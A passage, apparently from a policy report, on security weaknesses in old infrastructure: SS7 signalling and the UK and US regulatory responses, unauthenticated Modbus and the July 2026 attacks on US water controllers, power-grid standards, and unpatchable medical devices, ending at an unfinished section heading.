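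The most serious objection was that attackers would switch to other methods or to foreign numbers. 3G Telecommunications, which responded to the consultation, expected them to adopt methods that were harder to detect. Commsrisk, a telecoms news site, noted that Ofcom controls only UK numbers and predicted that spying would continue unless other countries adopted similar rules. Ofcom accepted that some attackers would move to foreign numbers but saw a benefit in removing addresses that other networks tended to trust. The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, urged other countries to follow, according to Mobile Europe.

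Jersey's regulator changed operators' licences to end global title leasing from 1 March 2026, the local news site Channel Eye reported. This closes a gap that Ofcom could not, because Ofcom has no power over how operators in the Crown Dependencies use their +44 numbers. But Ofcom's ban covers only SS7. The entry points that Citizen Lab traced to Jersey, Britain and Israel carried messages in Diameter, a newer protocol that does not use global titles, so an operator could comply with the ban and still sell Diameter access.

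It is too early to say how well the ban has worked. The last British leases were not due to end until October 2026, and Citizen Lab's count for the Swedish address stops in April 2025. A fall in malicious traffic from +44 numbers would show that operators had complied, but the total from all countries would also have to fall to show that fewer people were being tracked. The firewall companies that could measure that total publish little of their data.

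### The FCC's reversal

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US regulator, has relied mainly on voluntary measures by carriers. In March 2024 it opened an inquiry into how well their defences prevented the use of SS7 and Diameter to track people. Kevin Briggs, a telecommunications specialist at CISA, told the inquiry in a personal capacity that he believed attackers had repeatedly obtained the locations of phone users in the United States. Ofcom cites a May 2024 article by 404 Media that reported his description of attacks on American mobile networks.

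The FCC's next major step covered much more than signalling. In September 2024 news emerged that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by China, had broken into at least eight US communications companies. The following January, five days before a change of administration, the FCC ruled that a 1994 wiretapping law already required carriers to secure their networks. The law requires carriers to ensure that any interception within their "switching premises" has lawful authority. In *Protecting the Nation’s Communications Systems from Cybersecurity Threats* (2025), the FCC read this as a duty to keep out every unauthorised interceptor, across the whole company. It said carriers were unlikely to meet this duty without basic precautions such as replacing default passwords and patching known flaws. It also proposed rules that would have required a wide range of communications companies to write and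 follow plans for managing cyber risk.

SS7 has no patch, and passwords cannot repair it. The general duty might still have mattered, since a carrier that let outsiders intercept texts through its signalling links would arguably have breached it, but there was no time to test this. In February 2025, three trade associations representing wireless, cable and broadband companies asked the FCC to withdraw the ruling. In October they told the FCC that carriers had voluntarily sped up patching, tightened access to their systems, searched harder for intruders and committed to sharing more information about threats.

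On 20 November 2025 the FCC rescinded the ruling and withdrew the proposed rules, with Chairman Brendan Carr and Commissioner Olivia Trusty in the majority. They argued that the wiretapping law allows the FCC to write and enforce rules, but not to enforce its own reading of the law without first writing rules. They said the earlier commissioners had ignored the words "switching premises" and had acted without public notice or comment. They also considered the ruling ineffective, saying it imposed vague, uniform duties when a flexible partnership with carriers had worked better.

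Commissioner Anna Gomez dissented. She argued that unenforceable voluntary agreements would not stop state-backed hackers, and that Salt Typhoon would not have succeeded if cooperation had been enough.

The majority's legal argument is a reason to adopt proper rules after consultation, but the commissioners withdrew the proposed rules in the same order. Their practical argument is weaker. By the FCC's own account, Salt Typhoon used publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses, which the carriers had been free to fix before the attack. The carriers' new commitments may well have improved matters since then, but they apply only "where practical and commensurate with the risk", and none of the measures the FCC lists is specific to signalling between operators.

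The two regulators also had different evidence. Ofcom used its legal powers to question lessors about the voluntary code and compared their answers with traffic data from an outside company. The FCC's description of the improvements in the US draws heavily on letters from the carriers' trade associations. A 2022 report on the security of US telephone networks might help to test those claims, but CISA still has not released it. Senator Ron Wyden held up the nomination of a new CISA director in 2025 to press for its publication, and the agency said that July that it intended to publish the report.

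### Why closing the old networks at home is not enough

British operators have told the government that they will stop offering 2G and 3G by 2033. This will reduce the exposure of people who stay in the country, because their phones will no longer register on a network that uses SS7. But Ofcom says the operators will have to keep their SS7 connections and global titles after the shutdown so that customers can roam in countries that still have older networks.

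If the traveller in Nairobi makes the same trip in 2034 and her phone connects to a 3G network, that network will contact her British operator through SS7. The operator will have to answer or leave her without service, and an attacker may be able to use the same connection to look for her. British global titles will still work, so without the leasing ban, anyone who rented one could keep tracking people on old networks abroad. Attackers will still need access to the SS7 network, which limits how much AI alone can change the risk.

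British operators will need SS7 connections, and firewalls to guard them, until the foreign networks their customers visit have closed 2G and 3G. No single country controls when that happens, and many operators abroad have not announced a closing date. After that, roaming will depend on Diameter and its successors, and operators will still have to turn on the protections they have so far left unused.

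## Modbus and industrial controllers that obey any sender

Industrial plants have much the same weakness as telephone networks, except that one owner usually controls both ends of the connection. Modbus, a protocol that the American company Modicon introduced in 1979, gives a controller no way to tell who sent a command. A secure version came out in 2018, but few plants use it, even though a water company could adopt it without waiting for foreign operators to agree. Many owners have also connected old controllers to the internet, and in July 2026 attackers targeted more than a hundred such systems at US water utilities.

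### How Modbus works

Modbus is a protocol in which a control-room computer sends a controller requests to report a value, such as the water level in a tank, or to change one, such as the setting that turns a pump on. The controller checks that the request has the right form and arrived undamaged, then carries it out and replies. It doesn't check who sent the request, because a basic Modbus message has no place for a password or a signature. The damage check catches errors caused by electrical noise, but anyone can write a false message that passes it.

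Modicon designed Modbus for a cable inside a plant, so anyone who wanted to send a false command first had to get into the building. The protocol was simple enough to run on small, cheap devices, and other manufacturers built it into meters, pumps and boilers.

In 1999 Schneider Electric, which had acquired the Modicon brand, published a version of Modbus that carries the same messages over ordinary computer networks. This let an engineer read data from a distant pump at her desk. The controller still acted on any well-formed request, but now every computer on the network could send one. If a contractor adds a cellular modem to avoid driving to a pumping station and leaves it open to the internet, strangers can send requests too.

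Other industrial protocols have the same gap. The Rockwell controllers that attackers targeted in July 2026 use one called EtherNet/IP. According to the security company Forescout (2026), exposing it to the internet can let an outsider read a device's details or change its settings, depending on how the owner has configured it.

### The secure version and why few plants use it

The Modbus Organization, the trade body that maintains the protocol, released a version in 2018 that sends the old messages unchanged inside TLS, which also protects the connection between a browser and a bank's website. Each device holds a certificate that identifies it and a secret key that proves the certificate is its own. The control-room computer and the controller check each other's certificates before they exchange any Modbus messages. A certificate can also include a role, so a controller might let a trainee's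 workstation read the tank level but refuse its request to stop the pump.

These checks would stop a stranger on the plant's network from commanding the pump, but not an attacker who had taken over the control-room computer, because that computer has a valid certificate.

The lack of an agreed standard is therefore no longer the obstacle, though it still is for SS7. To find out what the obstacle is now, CISA interviewed owners and operators in the water, transport, chemical, energy and food sectors, and published the results in February 2026 as *Barriers to Secure OT Communication*. It worked with equipment makers and standards bodies on the study, according to *CISA Releases “Barriers to Secure OT Communication” Guidance for Owners and Operators* (2026) by WaterISAC, the group through which US water utilities share security warnings.

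Cost was a primary barrier to adopting secure protocols. According to Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on*, operators told CISA that upgrading a component to communicate securely can cost as much as the component did, and that some vendors charge a licence fee on top. Owners also have to train staff and may need faster hardware. Many found the cost of dividing up and monitoring the network more predictable and easier to justify to their managers.

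Most of the operators CISA interviewed also found it hard to manage keys and certificates, and needed outside help. Someone has to issue a certificate for every device, renew it before it expires and cancel it when the device leaves service. Responsibility for this was often unclear, since operators look after the devices and security staff look after the certificates. The industrial security consultant Peterson (2021) wrote in *Key Management and ICS* that plants had used so little cryptography near their machinery that managing keys had hardly come up. He admitted that even people who knew key management was important tended to push it aside.

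The operators feared that an expired certificate, which on a website causes a warning and perhaps some lost sales, could make a plant's controller discard a critical safety message. Some considered ignoring expiry dates until they had more confidence in the system. This would keep most of the protection against unknown senders, but an attacker could use a stolen certificate for longer.

Operators also worried about delay. One standard for electrical substations allows certain protective messages no more than three milliseconds from end to end, and older devices may be too slow to sign a message in that time. This is a serious objection for equipment that must cut off a faulty power line almost instantly, but it matters much less for a tank whose level changes over minutes.

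CISA found that operators resisted secure communication partly because many wrongly assumed it always meant encrypting everything, which would hide the contents of messages and make faults harder to trace. A plant can instead sign its messages, which proves who sent them and that nobody altered them on the way, and leave them readable. For a command to start a pump, knowing the sender is usually more important than secrecy. CISA advised owners to sign their control messages broadly and to encrypt only what has to be secret, such as passwords.

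Owners of old controllers can also use a gateway, a separate device that adds the checks for the controller. Two gateways could protect the link between a control room and a remote pumping station while the controller keeps using ordinary Modbus, though the last few metres of cable between gateway and controller would stay unprotected. Richard Groome of e2e-assure, which sells security monitoring, told Industrial News' *CISA flags OT comms barriers for operators* (2026) that many sites cannot safely add cryptography to their existing equipment and should ask for it in their next purchase.

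CISA wrote that secure industrial protocols have been available "for over two decades", MeriTalk reports. That is true of some protocols, but the secure version of Modbus was less than eight years old when the study came out. A plant that bought controllers in 2017 and keeps them for 10 to 15 years would normally replace them between 2027 and 2032, so some of the slow adoption is due to the age of the equipment. CISA's interviews explain why owners hesitate, but they don't show how many buyers of new controllers today choose the secure option and switch it on. Manufacturers could influence that choice a great deal by including the secure option in the basic price, as CISA urged them to do.

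### Aliquippa and Lviv

In November 2023, attackers took over a controller at a pumping station run by the water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. The station maintains water pressure for two nearby townships. The controller was made by an Israeli company, and the attackers put an anti-Israel message on its screen. The station shut down, but staff switched to manual operation and the water kept flowing. The US government blamed CyberAv3ngers, a group it links to Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

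It isn't clear that Modbus played any part. Christopher Hills of the security company BeyondTrust said the controller was reachable through Modbus on the public internet and that the attackers then used a factory password nobody had changed, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026). Microsoft, which identified the likely device from public data and a press photograph, pointed instead to an open control connection. In either case, the authority could have prevented the attack by changing the password and taking the controller off the internet.

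The attack on Lviv, in western Ukraine, depended much more on Modbus. In January 2024, during freezing weather, more than 600 apartment buildings lost heating for almost two days. That July, the industrial security firm Dragos reported on the malicious program used, which it named FrostyGoop. The program sent Modbus messages to the heating company's controllers, which then gave false measurements. Dragos believed the attackers had entered the company's network in spring 2023 through a flaw in a router.

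Unlike the Aliquippa attackers, these intruders were already inside a private network, where the controllers could not distinguish them from the heating company's staff. Authentication on the controllers would have given the attackers another obstacle, though in nine months they might have stolen a valid certificate. Whether the equipment inside a plant accepts commands from anyone matters more when the plant's outer boundary is better defended.

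### The water attacks of July 2026

On 26 and 27 July 2026, a coordinated attack hit control equipment at more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. Three days later, *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), from the FBI and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), warned of incidents in at least seven states. The attackers reached two models of Rockwell controller, the MicroLogix 1100 and 1400, directly over the internet. They changed settings and passwords so that operators could no longer see what the controllers were doing or, in some cases, control the equipment.

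In Plymouth, Minnesota, the attack affected two water towers and 14 sewage pumping stations. The city disconnected the controllers from the mobile network and ran the equipment by hand. In Braham, a city of fewer than 2,000 people, staff noticed that the well feeding the water tower had stopped working properly. They restored a backup and restarted the plant in 90 minutes, according to a CBS News account in ASIS International's *OT Cybersecurity Experts Call for More Controls, Grants* (2026). Nobody lost service, because the tower usually holds about two days' water. Officials asked residents to save water until the system was back, according to Willson's *‘Frightening’ cyberattacks on water utilities renew calls for regulations* (2026).

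Four different figures for the size of the campaign appeared within a month. *Water Cybersecurity Regulation* (2026), by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, explains that they measure different things and cannot be added together.

| Figure | Who gave it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| More than 30 water systems | Minnesota's IT department, 28 July | Systems that the attack hit in one state, whether or not it disrupted them |
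| At least seven states | FBI and EPA, 30 July | States where utilities had reported incidents to the FBI since 27 July |
| At least 12 states | Press reports, August | States where attackers had reportedly targeted utilities |
| Over 100 internet-exposed systems | CISA, 21 August | Systems that attackers targeted during July |

eSecurity Planet's *Hackers Target Over 100 U.S. Water Systems in a Single Month* (2026) points out that CISA's figure does not count successful break-ins or separate utilities. One utility can have many controllers. Nobody has published a complete count. The campaign may also have reached beyond water. An expert told NPR in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (2026) that he knew of victims in other sectors that use the same technology.

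Reports of the damage conflict too. SecureWorld wrote that, according to CISA, none of the attacks had caused significant disruption. Food Manufacturing's *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks* (2026) makes the same assessment without attributing it to CISA. But the FBI and EPA had reported in July that some of the activity "degraded water operations", with loss of pressure and flooding. Low pressure can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes. On the same day as the FBI and EPA report, CISA (2026) reported boil-water notices and sustained manual operation. *CISA Warns Water Utilities* (Paganini, 2026) quotes CISA's August guidance as mentioning "in some cases, operational disruptions".

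The agencies' own descriptions are a better guide than the phrase "no significant disruption", which is defensible if it means that nobody confirmed widespread contamination or a long loss of supply, but misleading if readers take it to mean that the attacks had no physical effects. Some of the effects could also have become worse. Paganini reports that attackers disabled alarms and automatic shutdowns in some cases, and the FBI and EPA said that at least one organisation had found altered control programs at several sites. Operators soon notice when they are locked out of a controller, but they may not notice a changed program or a disabled alarm until something else fails.

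The US government has not officially blamed anyone for the July campaign, though an Iranian link is plausible. CyberAv3ngers claimed responsibility for attacks on US infrastructure in a post reported on 31 July, but WaterISAC's *Ongoing Threat Activity Targeting PLCs* (2026) cautions that such groups often make claims to spread fear, whether or not the claims are true. According to Ampyx Cyber, investigators' preliminary view also pointed towards Iran. The attacks came during the war with Iran. Four days before the Minnesota attack began, US agencies updated a warning about Iranian-affiliated hackers who exploit PLCs.

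The methods were simple. WaterISAC reported that on some devices the attackers turned on passwords that the owners had never set. Michael Garcia, a former CISA policy official, told Willson that utilities had lacked basic controls "we've known about for, honestly, decades". The FBI and EPA also noticed that several victims had similar network setups from outside suppliers. An attacker who learns how one contractor connects its customers can repeat the attack on all of them, reaching many towns with little effort even without AI.

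Neither CISA's July alert nor the FBI and EPA notice mentions AI. Dana Simberkoff of the software company AvePoint told SecureWorld that AI helps attackers find exposed equipment and work faster, but that "the vulnerabilities were already there." Attacking a controller with no password already took little expertise, so there was little for AI to replace.

### How many controllers are exposed

On 3 August 2026, Forescout used Shodan, a search engine for connected devices, to count the Rockwell controllers that anyone could reach over the internet. It found 4,407, including 2,844 in the United States. The two models in the FBI and EPA notice made up about two-thirds of the American total. More than 70% of the American controllers were on mobile carriers' networks, which suggests that most connect through a cellular modem. CISA warned that operators, vendors or contractors may have installed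 such modems without recording them, so even a well-run utility may not know about every modem it has.

The number of exposed controllers fell 47% from a high of 7,814 in March 2020 to a low of 4,169 in June 2026, according to Forescout's historical figures, which also come from Shodan. Some owners evidently responded to years of warnings or replaced their equipment for other reasons. But at that rate of decline, about 2,000 controllers would still be exposed in 2033, and the count covers only one manufacturer.

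Forescout then looked at 22 exposed controllers in the cities that attackers had targeted. Nineteen ran firmware with a flaw that became public in 2017 and for which Rockwell has long offered a fix. An attacker could use the flaw to make the controller stop responding, but only if the owner had turned on Modbus, which Forescout could not confirm. CyberScoop noted that Forescout did not say attackers had broken into these controllers, or that the controllers belonged to the affected utilities.

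The figure of 19 out of 22 comes from a small, lopsided sample. Fifteen of the controllers were in one city, Eagan, with neighbouring network addresses, similar serial numbers and nearly uniform firmware. They may all belong to one owner who fell behind on updates. Forescout gave no comparable figure for all 4,407, so this evidence doesn't show how many exposed controllers are missing a patch from 2017.

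Updating the firmware would probably not have stopped the July attacks. Forescout found no confirmation that the attackers had exploited any catalogued flaw, and the effects that victims described did not require one. In March 2026, CISA added CVE-2021-22681, the unpatched flaw in other Rockwell controllers, to its list of flaws that attackers are known to use, but it does not affect the MicroLogix models.

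For most of these owners, the urgent problem was bad configuration, which they could correct with the equipment they had. The older MicroLogix 1100 is also becoming unpatchable. Rockwell discontinued it in April 2022, and Forescout, which counted 349 of the devices online, expects no more patches. Owners can quickly take the device off the internet, but any flaw found from now on will remain for as long as the device is in use.

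### The EPA's attempt to inspect cybersecurity

The EPA had tried to address such weaknesses three years before the attacks. States regularly inspect public water systems through sanitary surveys, which cover wells, pumps, treatment and storage. In March 2023 the EPA issued a memorandum telling states to include the cybersecurity of control systems in these surveys. This approach was attractive because inspectors were already visiting the plants and Congress did not have to pass a new law.

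Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa challenged the memorandum in court, joined by two water industry associations. They argued that the EPA was creating new legal duties without the public consultation that a rule requires. The associations also doubted that state inspectors had the skills to judge computer security. A federal appeals court put the memorandum on hold in July 2023, and the EPA withdrew it in October. RedState's *Iran-Linked Hackers Are Targeting America's Water Systems* (2026) reports that the states won, which is true in effect, but the court never finally ruled on whether the EPA had the power it claimed.

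The inspections might have prevented some of the 2026 attacks. States must normally survey community water systems every three years, so they could have reached most of them by the spring of 2026. A trained inspector might well have asked why a controller had its own modem and no password. But an inspector who relied on the utility's records would have missed an unrecorded modem, and the surveys cover drinking water, so they would not have included Plymouth's sewage pumping stations.

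The EPA kept some narrower powers. It can require utilities to assess their risks, keep an emergency plan and, in an emergency, fix critical flaws, according to *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky, 2026). The duty to assess and plan applies only to systems serving more than 3,300 people. About 45,000 systems, including Braham's, are smaller than that.

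Larger systems have not reliably met even these duties. In a 2024 enforcement alert, the EPA said that more than 70% of the systems it had inspected since September 2023 had failed to comply, according to techyes' *Cyberattack drinking water epa inspection enforcement alert*. Some still used factory passwords or let former employees keep their access. The EPA had taken more than 100 enforcement actions since 2020. It may have chosen to inspect utilities it already suspected, so the failure rate for all systems could be lower. But a utility can satisfy much of the law by completing an assessment, and the law sets no standard for how secure the equipment must be.

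In May 2026, two months before the attacks, Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, testified that the EPA had found "significant limitations in its authority" to close the gaps, according to RedState.

### What followed the attacks

Federal agencies first responded with guidance and free help, telling utilities to disconnect controllers from the internet, set strong passwords and practise manual operation. The EPA, which also offered technical assistance, had argued in an April 2026 notice that even systems with little money could make such improvements because they "often entail procedural changes rather than expensive hardware and software upgrades". This advice fits the July attacks well but is less well suited to a plant like Lviv's, where the attackers were already inside the network.

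The White House began a pilot with Texas in which security companies look for weaknesses at no charge to the utilities. By late November, a new group was helping rural utilities in 26 states (Geller, 2026, *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help*). A small utility with no security staff may find such help more useful than another warning. But the help is voluntary, and the utilities that need it most may be the least likely to ask for it.

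The Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, called for a "binding operational directive" that would require basic controls, according to ASIS International. CISA can issue such directives, but they bind only federal civilian agencies, so a directive would not apply to a city's water plant unless Congress changed the law.

Democratic Senators Adam Schiff and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Water Cyber Shield Act in August 2026. It would give the EPA the authority it lacked in 2023. The EPA would write standards in tiers, assess utilities and order them to fix serious weaknesses, while states with enough capacity could take over enforcement. The bill would also require state and locally owned systems to report incidents and would provide some money for security. Shelley Moore Capito, the Republican who chairs the Senate committee responsible for water, called the attacks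 "frightening" but told Willson that the solution was more resources.

A rival bill, U.S. Congress' *H.R. 2594* (2025), would create a Water Risk and Resilience Organization. People from the water sector would largely run it and write the requirements, which the EPA would approve. The American Water Works Association, one of the groups that fought the 2023 memorandum, supports the bill, arguing that it would combine the knowledge of utility managers and security experts with strong federal oversight.

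Each model has a weakness. The EPA has few people who know how a pumping station's controls work, so it could write a rule that ignores how plants run and causes the stoppages it was supposed to prevent. A body that utilities largely control may write rules that its members already meet. Neither bill had received a hearing by late August, according to Ampyx Cyber, and both will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends in January 2027.

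### Mandatory standards for the power grid

H.R. 2594 is modeled on the electricity industry's system of mandatory standards. In 2003 a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, and two years later Congress made reliability standards mandatory for the high-voltage grid. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) drafts the standards with industry experts and government representatives, according to the *Grid Security Issue Brief* (2026) from APPA, the association of publicly owned power companies. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them, and NERC can fine companies that break them. FERC approved the first full set of cybersecurity standards in January 2008.

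The rules are stricter for equipment whose failure would do more harm to the grid. At the stricter levels, companies must keep a record of their control systems, guard the boundary around them and check for new security patches at least every 35 days. If a company does not install a patch that applies to its equipment, it must write a plan to reduce the risk. The standards do not generally require companies to replace old protocols inside a substation, so a controller that accepts commands from any sender can stay in service behind a guarded boundary.

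At first, companies decided for themselves which of their assets were critical enough for the rules to apply. In April 2009 NERC's chief security officer, Michael Assante, wrote to the industry that only 29% of companies that owned or ran power stations, and under 63% of those that owned transmission lines, had identified even one critical asset. Some of the others may have had none, but some had an incentive to keep their lists short. FERC later approved fixed criteria, such as the size of a power station, which made it much harder for a company to exempt itself.

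Enforcement then uncovered problems that voluntary reporting would probably have missed. In 2019 NERC fined a power company $10 million for 127 violations, some of which had lasted for years. NERC withheld the company's name, but journalists identified it as Duke Energy, one of the largest in the country. FERC's own audits have generally found that companies meet most of the requirements, with some gaps. This is reasonable evidence that the standards changed what power companies do. It is much harder to tell whether the standards prevented attacks, because companies don't publish their intrusion rates from before and after the rules, and there is no similar grid without the rules for comparison.

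Water systems would be harder to supervise this way. NERC oversees a couple of thousand companies at most, and many have compliance departments. The United States has about 150,000 drinking water and wastewater systems, most of them small. If a water regulator graded its rules by potential harm, as NERC does, a town like Braham would probably fall in the lightest tier or outside the rules. A few basic requirements for every system, such as keeping controllers off the public internet and setting passwords, would cover the July attacks, and small towns could more easily afford them.

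## Medical devices that outlive their software

A hospital may own a scanner and still be unable to change its software. The maker tests the software and the machine together, a regulator clears them as one product, and usually only the maker's engineers can install an update. Hospitals therefore depend on the maker for fixes that a water utility could often make itself, and they can rarely turn a device off while they wait. Since March 2023, US law has required makers to plan for security updates when they submit a new device for clearance, but the law does little for the devices that hospitals already had.

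### How a device falls behind

Suppose a maker starts designing an MRI scanner in 2012 and builds its control computer on Windows 7. Design, testing and clearance take until 2015, and a hospital buys one in 2017. Microsoft ended ordinary support for Windows 7 in January 2020. If the hospital keeps the scanner for 16 years, roughly the service life that Canada's inventory implies for some types, it will run until 2033, 13 years after ordinary support ended.

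The maker could move the scanner to a newer version of Windows, but this might require a faster computer and new tests to show that the images are still accurate. Once the maker has stopped selling the model, it earns little from such work unless customers pay for the upgrade.

Meanwhile the list of known flaws grows. In *Securing the unpatchable in an age of AI-driven vulnerabilities*, an article for the network equipment company Cisco, Lee (2026) notes that even systems believed to run on a custom platform almost certainly contain common software components. When somebody uses AI to find a flaw in one of those components, every device that contains the component may have a new known flaw, even if nobody has examined the device.

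A patch can also endanger patients. In August 2017, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved a security update for about 465,000 pacemakers made by Abbott. Experience with earlier updates suggested that the update would completely disable 0.003% of the devices, or about 14 if every patient received it. The FDA advised against removing the pacemakers preemptively, since surgery is also risky and nobody had reported an attack on a patient.

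Devices outside the body are easier to remove, but patients may still need them. In January 2025 the FDA warned that outsiders could take control of a bedside monitor made by the Chinese company Contec. No patch existed. The FDA told users to stop using any monitor that depended on remote viewing and to keep using the others with their network connections disabled. Nurses could still read a disconnected monitor at the bedside, but not from a central station.

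A small hospital may have only one scanner. Most rural hospitals in the United States are more than 35 miles from another hospital, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Bolsters Protections for Americans' Access to Healthcare* (2024). A stroke patient needs a brain scan before doctors can choose a treatment, so driving to another hospital for one could be more dangerous for that patient than a flaw that an attacker might never use.

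### What regulators forbid and what they don't

Device makers and hospitals sometimes say a patch is missing because the FDA would have to approve it. The FDA has rejected this explanation since at least 2005, when it issued guidance saying that makers could usually release security patches without its prior review. It later published a fact sheet to correct this and other misunderstandings.

| Common belief | The FDA's position | What can still cause delay |
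|---|---|---|
| The FDA must approve every security patch | It usually does not review changes made only to improve security | The maker has to test the patch on the device |
| Hospitals may not patch devices themselves | They may need to, and should assess the risks with the maker | A warranty, a service contract or a password that only the maker has |
| Microsoft must show that a Windows patch is safe on a scanner | The scanner's maker must show this | The maker may test patches in batches, or not at all for an old model |

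A manufacturer must get a new FDA review for a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. A new operating system might meet that test, but a single patch seldom does. A hospital that alters a device enough to change its performance or intended use may also take on a manufacturer's legal duties.

The FDA has also given device makers a reason to act quickly. Under guidance from 2016, a maker that discovers a dangerous flaw can avoid formally reporting it to the agency if it warns customers within 30 days and distributes a fix within 60. The flaw must not have caused a death or serious injury, and the maker must belong to a group that shares information about threats.

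Relaxing the FDA's rules would remove little of the delay for ordinary patches. Testing takes time for good reason, because an update that slows an infusion pump's alarm could hurt someone. But a hospital can negotiate contract terms on warranties and passwords before it buys the device, when it has the most influence over the maker.

### WannaCry in England's hospitals

On Friday 12 May 2017, a program called WannaCry began spreading by itself between computers around the world, locking them and demanding payment. It was not aimed at England's National Health Service (NHS), but it was the largest cyberattack the service had suffered, according to *Investigation* (2017, revised April 2018), a report by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog.

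WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services. It infected 34 of them and disrupted the other 46 indirectly, for example because they shut systems down as a precaution or shared records with an infected trust. It also infected 595 family doctors' practices. Officials counted 6,912 cancelled hospital appointments and estimated the total at 19,494. At least 139 patients with suspected cancer had urgent appointments cancelled, and five hospitals diverted emergency patients elsewhere. On the evening of the attack, a security researcher activated a "kill switch" in the program, which stopped it from locking more computers.

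No NHS organisation reported that WannaCry had harmed a patient, but a delayed diagnosis may cause harm that nobody connects with the attack. Ghafur and colleagues later compared hospital records and found that infected hospitals had about 6% fewer admissions during the attack but no rise in deaths, which are a crude measure of harm. The health department estimated in 2018 that the attack had cost the NHS about £92 million, mostly for IT work afterwards.

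Officials told the National Audit Office that most of the NHS devices infected by WannaCry ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported. People often blame the damage on Windows XP, which Microsoft had stopped supporting in 2014 and which about 5% of the NHS's computers and medical equipment still used. Microsoft had released a Windows 7 patch 59 days before the attack, and NHS Digital, the service's national IT body, had twice asked trusts to install it. *Lessons learned review of the WannaCry Ransomware Cyber Attack* (Smart, 2018), by the NHS's chief information officer, concluded that this was "not an attack on unsupported software" and found that none of the 80 affected trusts had applied the patch. Better firewall settings would have protected them even without the patch.

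Most of the infected computers were therefore merely unpatched. But the infection count may understate the trouble with XP. Kryptos Logic, the company where the researcher worked, found that XP machines often crashed instead of becoming infected, which also makes them unusable to a hospital.

Medical equipment was harder to protect. WannaCry infected 1,220 pieces of diagnostic equipment, about 1% of the NHS total, and hospitals disconnected other devices to keep them safe. Some MRI scanners had Windows XP built in. Their makers generally managed the software, and the trusts could not install updates themselves. Smart adds that a scanner could be working normally while the computer doctors used to view its images was infected or disconnected.

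NHS England and NHS Digital said makers' support for these devices was often poor. Healthcare in Europe's *NHS remains vulnerable to cyberattack* reports that AXREM, the trade association for British imaging equipment suppliers, said patches were available for imaging systems and stressed the need for strong network defences. Both accounts could be true if the patches existed but hospitals had to wait for an engineer to install them. Two days into the attack, officials were still asking trusts how many and what types of diagnostic devices it had infected.

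Microsoft released a patch for XP immediately after the attack. The company could have written one earlier, so part of the obstacle was commercial, but a scanner's maker would still have had to test and install it.

Warnings alone had achieved little before 2017. NHS Digital had inspected 88 trusts, all of which failed, but it had no power to make them fix anything. After the attack, officials provided £21 million for major trauma centres and ambulance trusts, a further £25 million for organisations that had not dealt with serious security alerts, and an initial £150 million for the following three years. XP's share of NHS devices fell from about 5% on the day of the attack to 1.8% by January 2018. If the two figures are comparable, the NHS removed well over half of its XP systems in eight months, so it could probably have removed many of them sooner. The ones left were presumably the hardest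 to replace, such as computers built into scanners.

### How many hospital devices have known flaws

Recent figures come mainly from companies that sell software for monitoring hospital devices. In March 2025 one of them, Claroty, published an analysis of more than 2.25 million connected medical devices at 351 healthcare organisations. It found that 9% of the devices had a flaw on CISA's list of flaws that attackers are known to have used, and that 99% of the organisations had at least one such device. On average, each organisation had about 6,400 medical devices, nearly 600 of them with such a flaw.

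Other companies have published much higher percentages. In January 2022 Cynerio reported that 53% of the connected devices at more than 300 hospitals and other health facilities had a known critical flaw. Its sample of over 10 million devices included non-medical equipment. Two months later Palo Alto Networks reported that 75% of the more than 200,000 infusion pumps it had scanned had known security gaps.

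Much of the difference comes from what each company counted. Thousands of flaws are rated serious but have never been used in a known attack, so Claroty's test is much harder to meet. Because Cynerio and Palo Alto Networks also studied different equipment three years earlier, the fall from 75% or 53% to 9% is not evidence of improvement. All three companies gain from alarming results, and they probably drew their data largely from customers, who may know more about their devices than other hospitals do.

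The headline percentages also don't show how many of the flaws are unpatchable. They include both pumps that a technician could fix with an existing patch and pumps that need replacing because their maker has closed. A hospital would need that breakdown to plan its budget, and would have to get much of it from the makers.

### Section 524B

In December 2022 Congress added section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the main US law on medical devices. The section applies to "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. In the FDA's view, even a device with only a USB port may be able to connect.

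A maker that asks the FDA to clear or approve such a device must submit a plan for finding and dealing with flaws after the device goes on sale, including a way for outside researchers to report them. It must have processes that give reasonable assurance that the device is secure. It must also provide a software bill of materials, which lists the device's commercial, open-source and other software components. If researchers find a flaw in a widely used component, a hospital can use the list to check whether its pumps contain that component without taking one apart.

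The maker must then keep supplying patches, on a regular schedule it can justify for known flaws that pose an unacceptable risk, and as soon as possible for critical ones. Failing to do so is a prohibited act, so the FDA can take action after the device is on the market. But the law sets no minimum number of years for supplying patches. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets support periods for many connected products, exempts devices covered by the EU's medical device rules.

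Section 524B covers submissions made from 29 March 2023. At first the FDA generally helped makers correct incomplete submissions, and from October 2023 it was prepared to refuse them. The law does not cover a device cleared before it took effect unless the maker changes the device enough to need a new review. The maker can keep selling new units of the old model, so a hospital that bought a scanner in 2024 might have one that the law does not cover, and could still be using it in 2040.

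A practical argument for exempting old devices was that some cannot accept a patch, so requiring one would in effect have required a recall. But the exemption also covers devices that their makers could easily patch. It may even discourage improvements, since a maker that substantially redesigns an old model must make it meet the new requirements.

The FDA has other powers over old devices. In June 2019 it announced that Medtronic was recalling certain insulin pumps because someone nearby could connect to them by radio and change the dose. Medtronic could not fix the pumps with an update, so it offered patients newer models. The company identified about 4,000 people in the United States who might be using the old pumps. A recall can deal with a strictly unpatchable flaw, but only for one product at a time and after somebody has shown that the danger is serious.

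### Who is responsible when support ends

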